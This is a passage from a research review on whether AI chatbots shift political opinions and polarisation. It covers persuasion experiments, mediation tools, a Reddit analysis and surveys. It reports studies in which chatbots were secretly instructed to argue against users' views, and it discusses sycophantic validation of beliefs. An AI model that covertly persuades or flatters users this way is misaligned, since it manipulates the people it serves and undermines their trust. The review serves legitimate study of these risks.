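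In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, preferences moved by up to 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they already knew a lot about the candidates. Scientific American reports that the least politically informed participants were the easiest to persuade. The effect in Canada fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

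Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real campaign adverts. Their two experiments covered seven models and 19,145 people. In the first, a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advert. These figures count people who came to support the policy, so they can't be compared directly with shifts on a 100-point scale.

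The adverts lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns. The result is good evidence that a conversation persuades better than an advert, but not that an AI persuades better than a person given the same time. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Even if information usually persuades, an instruction to use facts doesn't help every model. It made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

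*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares people and machines more fairly. Both sides argued by text about the same ten British policies, and the researchers offered most of the human experts prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the shift each group produced, compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

| Persuader | Shift (points) |
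|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't make them significantly more persuasive, probably because they couldn't match the AI's speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

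That limit cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its effect by 4.2 points. At 0.30 points per claim, the loss would have been 7.5 points, so each additional claim probably adds less than the one before. Participants were poor at spotting errors. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

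The AI could also affect behaviour. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The format may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, because participants could not see or hear them.

### Slant without an instruction to persuade

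In experiments by Fisher and colleagues, people talked to models that the researchers had made partisan, then gave opinions on policies and divided up a public budget. According to the summary by Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, participants moved towards the model's side, even when it opposed their own party. The models influenced them largely by framing the choices, for instance in terms of security or fairness. Recognising the bias gave participants little protection. Most people who ask a chatbot about politics, however, use one that has not been instructed to change their mind.

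A Yale-led experiment came closer to ordinary use because it also tested a model's default output. In the experiment, described in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, 1,912 people read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and 1968 student protests for greater representation of ethnic minorities in academia. Those who read GPT-4o's default summaries gave slightly more liberal answers about related issues today than those who read the Wikipedia entries.

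One of the researchers called the effects "modest" but suggested that they could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment did not test this, and a larger effect would not polarise people if it shifted everyone's views equally in the same direction. The researchers also measured GPT-4o's slant relative to Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own.

Framing can also push people away. In their own experiment, Wise and colleagues had 336 people discuss US defence spending with a neutral chatbot or with one that argued for more or less spending by appealing to particular values. A third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts became firmer in their original position, as did more than half of liberals who talked to the one favouring increases. But 178 of the 514 people recruited did not finish or were excluded, and some ratings would have moved that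 way by chance. In the much larger persuasion experiments, people who disagreed with a chatbot moved towards its position on average, so such backfire is probably an exception.

Distrusting a chatbot may protect people from its slant better than just noticing the slant. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. Here distrust did harm, because it made people less likely to accept what most economists believe.

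### Arguing politely with people's strongest opinions

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) tested whether a chatbot's manner matters when it argues against someone. They asked 1,035 Americans about gun regulation, energy, the budget deficit and the war in Ukraine. A chatbot built on GPT-4o-mini then argued against each participant's most extreme opinion, except in a control group, which chatted about firefighters.

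One version of the chatbot was blunt, a second hedged its claims and acknowledged the user's points, and a third did the same but also asked questions. If a user wanted stricter gun laws, the blunt version might reply that such laws don't work. The third might say that it understands the wish to prevent shootings, mention people who keep a gun for protection, and ask what the user thinks of their concern.

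The blunt and listening versions each reduced attitude extremity by almost 0.3 SD compared with the control group. After talking to the listening version, people also felt 0.23 SD warmer towards those who disagreed with them than the control group did, and 0.55 SD warmer than people who had talked to the blunt version. The blunt version therefore seems to have moderated people's opinions while making them like their opponents less.

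The effect on extremity is less certain than the effect on feelings. In the first of the two experiments, with 508 committed partisans, the groups did not differ significantly in extremity, and the evidence for an effect depends on combining both experiments. The researchers measured everything straight after the chat.

### A chatbot that defies its party label

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) changed people's feelings without changing their opinions. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that claimed to support one party. The chatbot either agreed or disagreed with the participant, regardless of which party it claimed to support. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a "Republican" chatbot that also opposed them.

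A chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant reduced affective polarisation by 5.3 points, or 11%, mostly by making people warmer towards that party. It also narrowed the perceived gap between the parties' positions by 19%. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed reduced affective polarisation by 3.1 points, but mainly because people cooled towards their own side, which also counts as an improvement on the usual measure.

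The researchers compared each result with that of a chat in which an own-party chatbot agreed with the participant. That chat may have raised affective polarisation, which would make the reductions look larger than they were. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so few people might choose to have them.

### Debate, discussion and devil's advocates

Teachers often ask students to argue against their own opinion, and classroom studies suggest that this reduces polarisation. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when the opponent was a chatbot. They assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view, either with a chatbot that took the other side or alone in an essay.

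People who defended their own view to the chatbot moved further towards the opposing position than those who played devil's advocate (0.20 SD), so their ideological polarisation fell more. Their affective polarisation, the gap between their opinions of people on each side, also fell more (0.21 SD).

The likely reason is that the chatbot argued the side the participant did not. If a supporter of postal voting defends it, the chatbot lists the risks, some of which may be new to them, but if the same person argues against it, the chatbot gives reasons for it that they already accept.

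The researchers also compared an adversarial debate with a cooperative discussion. The format made no significant difference for people who defended their own view. Among devil's advocates, discussion reduced the gap in feelings by 0.26 SD more than debate did. In an unplanned analysis, devil's advocates also became slightly better at seeing other people's perspectives during the two weeks after the first session. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether using a chatbot works better than writing without one.

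### Moderate opinions without more respect

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that persuading people to moderate their opinions on policy usually doesn't reduce their dislike of opponents. In two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on the role of teachers' own political opinions in the classroom. Opinions moved by 2.5 to 4 points towards the other side, but people did not reliably become more willing to see opposing views as reasonable and deserving of respect. If dislike of opponents came mainly from disagreement about policy, it should have fallen as opinions moderated.

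The researchers compared a standard message with a message tailored to the reader, a direct argument, and a "motivational interview" that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. None of these three clearly beat the standard message. In the British experiments of 2025, a conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but the American experiments could easily have missed an advantage of that size. Half of 2.5 to 4 points is about 1.3 to 2 points, and the American experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more.

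Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested a chatbot that tried to move people towards the middle of the scale. The chatbot reduced ideological polarisation over American support for Ukraine by about 20 percentage points. In a second experiment, it moderated opinions about as well as paid human persuaders and a fixed text. Only the chatbot also improved some measures of affective polarisation, so a fixed text may be enough to moderate opinions but not to improve feelings.

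### Chatbots that mediate between people

An AI can also help people conduct their own arguments without taking part. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in an online political conversation an assistant that suggested ways to word their messages, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both people became more willing to let political opponents express and promote their views, but neither changed position on the policy. The result shows that relations between opponents can improve while their disagreement stays the same, although greater tolerance is not the same as greater warmth.

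The "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, instead looks for a position that a whole group can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on thousands of people in the United Kingdom. It works in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several statements meant to represent the group.
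3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the rankings to choose one.
4. The members criticise the chosen statement, and the system writes a revised version.

Unlike ordinary RLHF, the system predicts each member's preferences separately. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their positions on the questions also moved closer together, so ideological polarisation within the groups fell, but this doesn't show that affective polarisation changed. A statement that everyone accepts can still be vague or factually wrong, because the system optimises for agreement and doesn't check facts.

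### How the same power can narrow or widen divisions

A persuasive chatbot can reduce or increase polarisation, depending on whom it talks to and which side it takes. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, chatbots promoting a candidate strongly affected people who opposed that candidate but only slightly strengthened the views of those who already agreed.

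Suppose a chatbot moves people by 1 point when it argues against their side and by 0.25 points when it argues for their side. The table applies these invented figures to the four users at −3, −1, +1 and +3, whose positions have a variance of 5.

| What the chatbot does | New positions | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Argues against each user's own side | −2, 0, 0, +2 | 2 |
| Argues for the right with everyone | −2, 0, +1.25, +3.25 | 3.6 |
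| Argues for the right with right-wing users only | −3, −1, +1.25, +3.25 | 5.5 |
| Argues for each user's own side | −3.25, −1.25, +1.25, +3.25 | 6.1 |

In the second row, a one-sided campaign reduces polarisation while shifting the average opinion to the right. Lower polarisation therefore does not prove that a chatbot has treated both sides fairly.

A conversation with a chatbot that opposes a person's views shifts opinions more than one with a chatbot that supports them, so divisions are easier to narrow than to widen. But people may have far more conversations with chatbots that share their views. With these figures, four supportive conversations for every opposing one would cancel the advantage, if their effects simply added up. Feelings may not follow the same pattern, since the blunt chatbot brought opinions closer but made people colder towards their opponents.

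### How long the effects last

Persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. In the British experiments of 2025, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, so about a seventh remained. If the effect had shrunk by 60% every month, only about 1% would have been left after five months. The human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. The experiments used different models and issues, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how persuasion fades.

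About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI or a canvasser gave no more from a new bonus than the control group did.

Attempts to reduce division have had mixed results. Walter's effect on opinions about Ukraine lasted a month. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the changes in feelings had disappeared after a month. The only remaining effect was that people who had met a dissenter from their own party saw themselves as further from that party on the issue. Changes in opinions may last longer than changes in feelings, but few researchers have measured feelings again later.

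### Paid conversations and ordinary ones

All these experiments paid participants, and most assigned them a topic or a side to discuss. In ordinary life, someone who dislikes a chatbot's argument can change the subject or close the window. Some participants were clearly interested, since those in the British experiments of 2025 stayed for seven turns on average when they could have left after two without losing pay. But they had all signed up for a survey, and people who avoid political discussion may react differently.

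Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have made them more guarded than unsuspecting users, or more willing to listen because that was the task. In an eight-week experiment closer to ordinary use, covert persuasion moved opinion much less than a single open conversation did.

The number of people a chatbot reaches may matter more than how well it argues. If one adult in 50 had a conversation that shifted their opinion by 12.9 points, the average adult opinion would move by about 0.26 points, and by 0.04 points once the effect had faded to 1.9 points. Even a shift this small could matter in a very close vote, especially if a campaign reached undecided people just before it. Regular users might move further, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase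 the effect.

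## Evidence from everyday use

Outside a persuasion experiment, a chatbot can argue about a subject only if the user raises it or the conversation offers an opening. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much difference this makes. They gave 3,160 Americans a working chatbot and secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue with them. The other evidence from everyday use comes from Reddit comments and surveys, which make it much harder to tell what effects chatbots have.

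### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot offered web search, file uploads and voice, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks, such as planning a trip, to help them get used to the product and trust it.

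In August 2026 the researchers put 1,422 of them in a "stealth" group and added a paragraph to the group's system prompt about universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. If a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, the model was to argue against the user's existing view of UBI in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. For example, a supporter of UBI who asked how to budget after losing a job might get sound advice, followed by a remark about what UBI would cost taxpayers.

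The other 1,738 people used the ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of them were due to have one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, and everyone else chatted about autumn. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday subjects lead to it.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21.

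The covert effect was certainly small, and there may not have been one. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.069 SD, and it counts as significant because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which tests only for movement in the intended direction. The interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no significant effect.

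### What an intent-to-treat estimate measures

Only 60% of the stealth group ever had a conversation that mentioned UBI, but the figure of 0.034 SD covers the whole group because it is an intent-to-treat estimate. It compares everyone assigned to a treatment with everyone assigned to the alternative, whether or not the treatment reached them. For example, if half of a group hears an argument and moves by 0.07 SD, and the other half hears nothing and does not move, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.035 SD.

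Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but dropping people who never encountered the topic can undo that. People who ask a chatbot about jobs and taxes differ from those who ask about recipes, and their opinions might have changed anyway. The full-group figure is also useful in practice because it estimates how far a company would shift its users' opinions by changing the prompt for all of them.

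To estimate the effect on people who did hear the argument, researchers divide the intent-to-treat effect by the share of people whom the assignment reached. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of having at least one conversation that argued the intended side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% because some mentions of UBI didn't argue that side. Dividing the intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives about 0.07 SD, assuming that the hidden instruction affected opinions only through those conversations. That is still a fifth of 0.36 SD, so the rarity of the topic explains only part of the gap between covert and overt persuasion.

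### Why covert persuasion did so little

The 60% figure understates how hard the topic was to introduce. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put economic conversation starters on the home page. Both changes applied to all groups, which kept the comparison fair. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching 60% without them would have taken 11 more weeks.

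When the chatbot did raise UBI, the sentences naming the policy came to a median of only 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Raising it more often did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group's opinions shifted no more. The groups differed by only about one conversation per person, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of repetition.

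Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the overt effect straight after the chat, but some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. The covert effect was 0.10 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before that survey, and 0.06 SD for openings in the previous week. The researchers didn't assign people to these groups at random, but the pattern suggests that the effect fades. If the overt effect of 0.36 SD faded as fast as the effects in the British persuasion experiments of 2025, it would have been about 0.14 SD after a month. Velez and colleagues cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

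Several checks make a technical failure unlikely. In a separate experiment, one open conversation about universal basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude, so the models could persuade people. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so uneven dropout can't explain the result.

A pilot during the first four weeks shows that a hidden instruction can persuade people when the conversation is about the subject of the instruction. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. They had secretly told one version to argue that social media benefits mental health and the other to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, of which 0.10 SD remained three weeks later and a statistically insignificant 0.03 SD after nine weeks. The UBI result shows how little a chatbot achieves by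 slipping a remark into other conversations, but is weaker evidence about slanted answers to people who ask about a policy directly.

Some users noticed the hidden persuasion. Compared with people who used the ordinary chatbot, the stealth group agreed slightly more that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both 0.11 SD). Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried this would lose customers, but the evidence for that is weak because the stealth group sent about as many messages as everyone else. Participants had also agreed to take part in a study that might show them persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious.

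### Sycophancy, elections and years of use

The hidden instruction told the chatbot to disagree with everyone, which is the opposite of sycophancy. In an unplanned analysis, opponents of UBI moved 0.057 SD towards it and supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it, so the two sides ended about 0.08 SD closer together. The experiment can't show the effect of ordinary sycophancy, because every group received whatever amount the two models normally produce. Sycophancy also doesn't require a suitable opportunity, since a model can agree with any opinion the user states.

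A general slant could affect every political answer, so it would reach people more often than remarks about one policy. Velez and colleagues point out that auditors could also detect such a slant more easily. That would help expose a company that had secretly changed its chatbot. But detection wouldn't show how an existing slant affects users, and auditors still disagree about which chatbots are slanted.

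The researchers expect covert persuasion to be even weaker in a prominent election or on a more polarised issue, where people's views are firmer. That is plausible for committed partisans. It is less plausible for an undecided voter who asks a chatbot for advice the day before voting, because the voter has raised the subject and the effect has little time to fade.

Over several years, the result depends on how much of the persuasion lasts from month to month. Suppose a chatbot shifts a person's views by 0.03 SD each month. If 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month, the total levels off at 0.05 SD. If 90% survives, it approaches 0.3 SD. The cancelled survey would have helped to show which figure is closer to the truth. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a 2026 preprint by political scientists, predicts that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to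 achieve, partly because most people will continue to follow little political news.

Participants were also more Democratic and more politically active than the voters the researchers had emailed. Of those who answered the final survey, 51% were registered Democrats and 17% Republicans, and 84% had voted in 2024. The researchers paid them $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so lighter users would probably have come across the topic even less often.

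### Reddit's largest political forum after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 gave researchers a different way to study everyday use. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They conclude that liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, while both groups became less hostile. They stress that text alone can't show a change in beliefs.

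The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by looking for phrases that one party had used more than the other in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "gas prices" for Republicans. They compared scores in the three months before and after ChatGPT's release, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier to remove seasonal patterns. This method, called difference-in-differences, gave an estimated effect of −0.0030 for liberal-leaning commenters and +0.0026 for conservative-leaning ones.

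Adding up the coefficients behind those estimates gives each group's position in all four periods, relative to autumn 2021. A positive number means more conservative.

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors | Change in distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 | −0.0058 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 | −0.0063 |
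| December 2022–February 2023, after the release | +0.0042 | −0.0023 | −0.0065 |

The two groups did not move apart after the release of ChatGPT. They had moved closer together the previous winter but did not do so again, and Wang and colleagues count this difference as polarisation. They acknowledge that it is a deviation from the 2021 pattern and not an absolute divergence. Their interpretation is right only if the groups would have moved closer again without ChatGPT.

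The way the researchers sorted commenters gives good reason to doubt that. They classed people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, which includes the first period in the table. Suppose someone with no consistent leaning happened to write about gas prices that October. The researchers would class this person as conservative because of the comment, which would also raise the person's average for that autumn. By winter the average would return to normal, and it would look as if a conservative had become more moderate. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It could not happen again the following winter, because the researchers did not use either of the later periods to sort people.

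Wang and colleagues found an effect about four times as large among less active authors, and attribute the difference to this group's greater use of ChatGPT. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because an average based on a few comments is more likely to be extreme by chance.

To rule out other causes, they repeated the analysis with false release dates. Moving the date back a year gave effects as large as the real ones but in the opposite direction (+0.0033 for liberals and −0.0030 for conservatives). The researchers take this as evidence that no general trend towards polarisation was under way. But the sorting would also produce this reversal, because each group looks most extreme in the months used to define it. The result for a false date six months before the release fits this explanation too. Using the date of the 2022 midterm elections gave only small changes, which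 makes the elections an unlikely cause but doesn't test whether the sorting produced the effects. A better test would sort authors by comments written before all four periods.

### Which comments ChatGPT helped to write

The researchers attribute the polarisation to people using ChatGPT to write replies that echoed the posts they answered. To test this, they ran the comments through a detector that OpenAI had released in 2019 for an earlier model, GPT-2, and counted the 30% with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted. These comments were also longer and more predictable on average, and used more passive verbs, as AI-written text often does.

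The detector seems to work poorly on Reddit comments. It gave the median comment only a 16.5% chance of being human, although three of the four periods came before ChatGPT. The paper's example of AI-assisted writing, a comment whose author said it quoted ChatGPT, scored 13%. A quarter of all comments scored below 1%, so this one probably scored above the cut-off for AI writing and was counted as human.

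Wang and colleagues argue that random errors average out over millions of comments, but a systematic tendency to mistake longer or more formal comments for AI would not. There is also little sign that less active authors began using ChatGPT in large numbers. The detector rated their comments as slightly more human after ChatGPT's release than before. The researchers again infer greater AI use by comparing this change with the previous winter, when the ratings had shifted further towards human.

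Replies in the AI-assisted category moved further from their author's usual slant towards that of the post or comment they answered. Liberals' replies became more liberal when they answered another liberal and less liberal when they answered a conservative. The researchers describe this as consistent with sycophancy. However, a liberal who answers a complaint about gas prices by explaining that presidents don't control them would also score as more conservative, just for using the phrase "gas prices". Longer replies contain more such phrases, so the AI-assisted category might show more echoing even if ChatGPT had written none of the replies. Running the same comparison on comments from before ChatGPT's release would help to separate the two explanations.

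The fall in hostility is better supported, because it did happen in the winter after the release and the researchers hadn't sorted authors by hostility. The fall was tiny, about 0.03 SD. A separate measure of toxic language fell by less than 0.01 SD, which was not significant at the 5% level.

Comments classified as human also became less hostile. The researchers suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the tone of the forum and that people adapted. But the release came three weeks after the midterm elections, and 2021 had no equivalent vote, so people may just have become less angry once the elections were over. The tests with false dates covered slant but not hostility. Polite language is also not the same as lower affective polarisation, since people can write courteously about a party they detest.

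### What users say about their own beliefs

The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed more than 2,000 people in two samples for *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*. It asked them directly whether chatbots had changed their beliefs.

| Effect on important beliefs | AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| More certain | 44.5% | 38.5% |
| Less certain | 4.8% | 13.9% |

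Similar shares of people said that chatbots and social media made them more certain, but almost three times as many said that social media made them less certain as said the same of chatbots. This fits the idea that chatbots rarely challenge their users. It also fits the fact that social media shows people arguments they didn't ask for, while most chatbot conversations begin with the user's own question.

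The Collective Intelligence Project attributes the reinforcement to sycophancy. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* states that AI is "reinforcing beliefs more powerfully than social media". Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* goes further, claiming that the more people talk to AI, "the more certain they become". The survey cannot support any of these causal claims, for several reasons.

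People can't observe what they would have believed without the chatbot. Someone who has grown surer of an opinion over a year may credit the chatbot when friends or the news had more influence. A chatbot can also influence people without their realising it.

People also use chatbots and social media for different things. If they take factual questions to a chatbot and read arguments on social media, their survey answers reflect those uses as well as the technologies. Greater certainty may also be justified. Someone who checks whether vaccines cause autism and becomes surer that they don't gives the same survey answer as someone whose chatbot has endorsed a conspiracy theory. Neither has necessarily moved further from people on the other side, so the question doesn't measure polarisation.

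Correlations within the survey have a similar problem. People who scored higher on a scale of delusional thinking were more likely to seek validation from AI for beliefs that people around them had dismissed (a correlation of 0.37). Chatbots might have encouraged the delusional thinking, the delusional thinking might have led people to seek that validation, or loneliness might have contributed to both.

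The survey is more useful as evidence of what people want. 77.4% of respondents agreed that AI should offer alternative viewpoints or corrections when users discuss inaccurate topics, while 37% named "validation and understanding" as a main benefit of using it. People may want both correction and validation, or may want correction mainly for others.

### The missing field experiment

The best test would randomly assign people to use an ordinary chatbot for months or to go without one, then compare polarisation in the two groups. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Longer trials exist, but they measure other outcomes. For example, in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days, with or without personalisation. Their feelings of closeness to the chatbot changed mainly through repeated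 use, not personalisation, and the study did not cover politics.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes the kind of field experiment that is missing. It sets out two rival predictions. If sycophancy dominates, AI use should make people more polarised or extreme, especially frequent users and those whose politics the model can easily infer. If balanced information and counterarguments dominate, it should reduce dislike between the parties.

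Research on social media shows that such experiments are possible. During the 2020 US election campaign, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of thousands of Facebook users for three months. They found no measurable effect on ideological extremity or affective polarisation.

A chatbot experiment would be harder to run, because many people already use chatbots and researchers can't easily stop them. Researchers could instead offer free subscriptions to a random half of a group of non-users and compare everyone offered one with everyone who wasn't, which would again give an intent-to-treat estimate. If 30% of people took up the offer and using the chatbot changed their polarisation by 0.1 SD, the difference between the full groups would be only 0.03 SD. With the precision Velez and colleagues achieved, detecting that difference four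 times out of five would take more than 7,000 people, nearly three times as many as answered their final survey.
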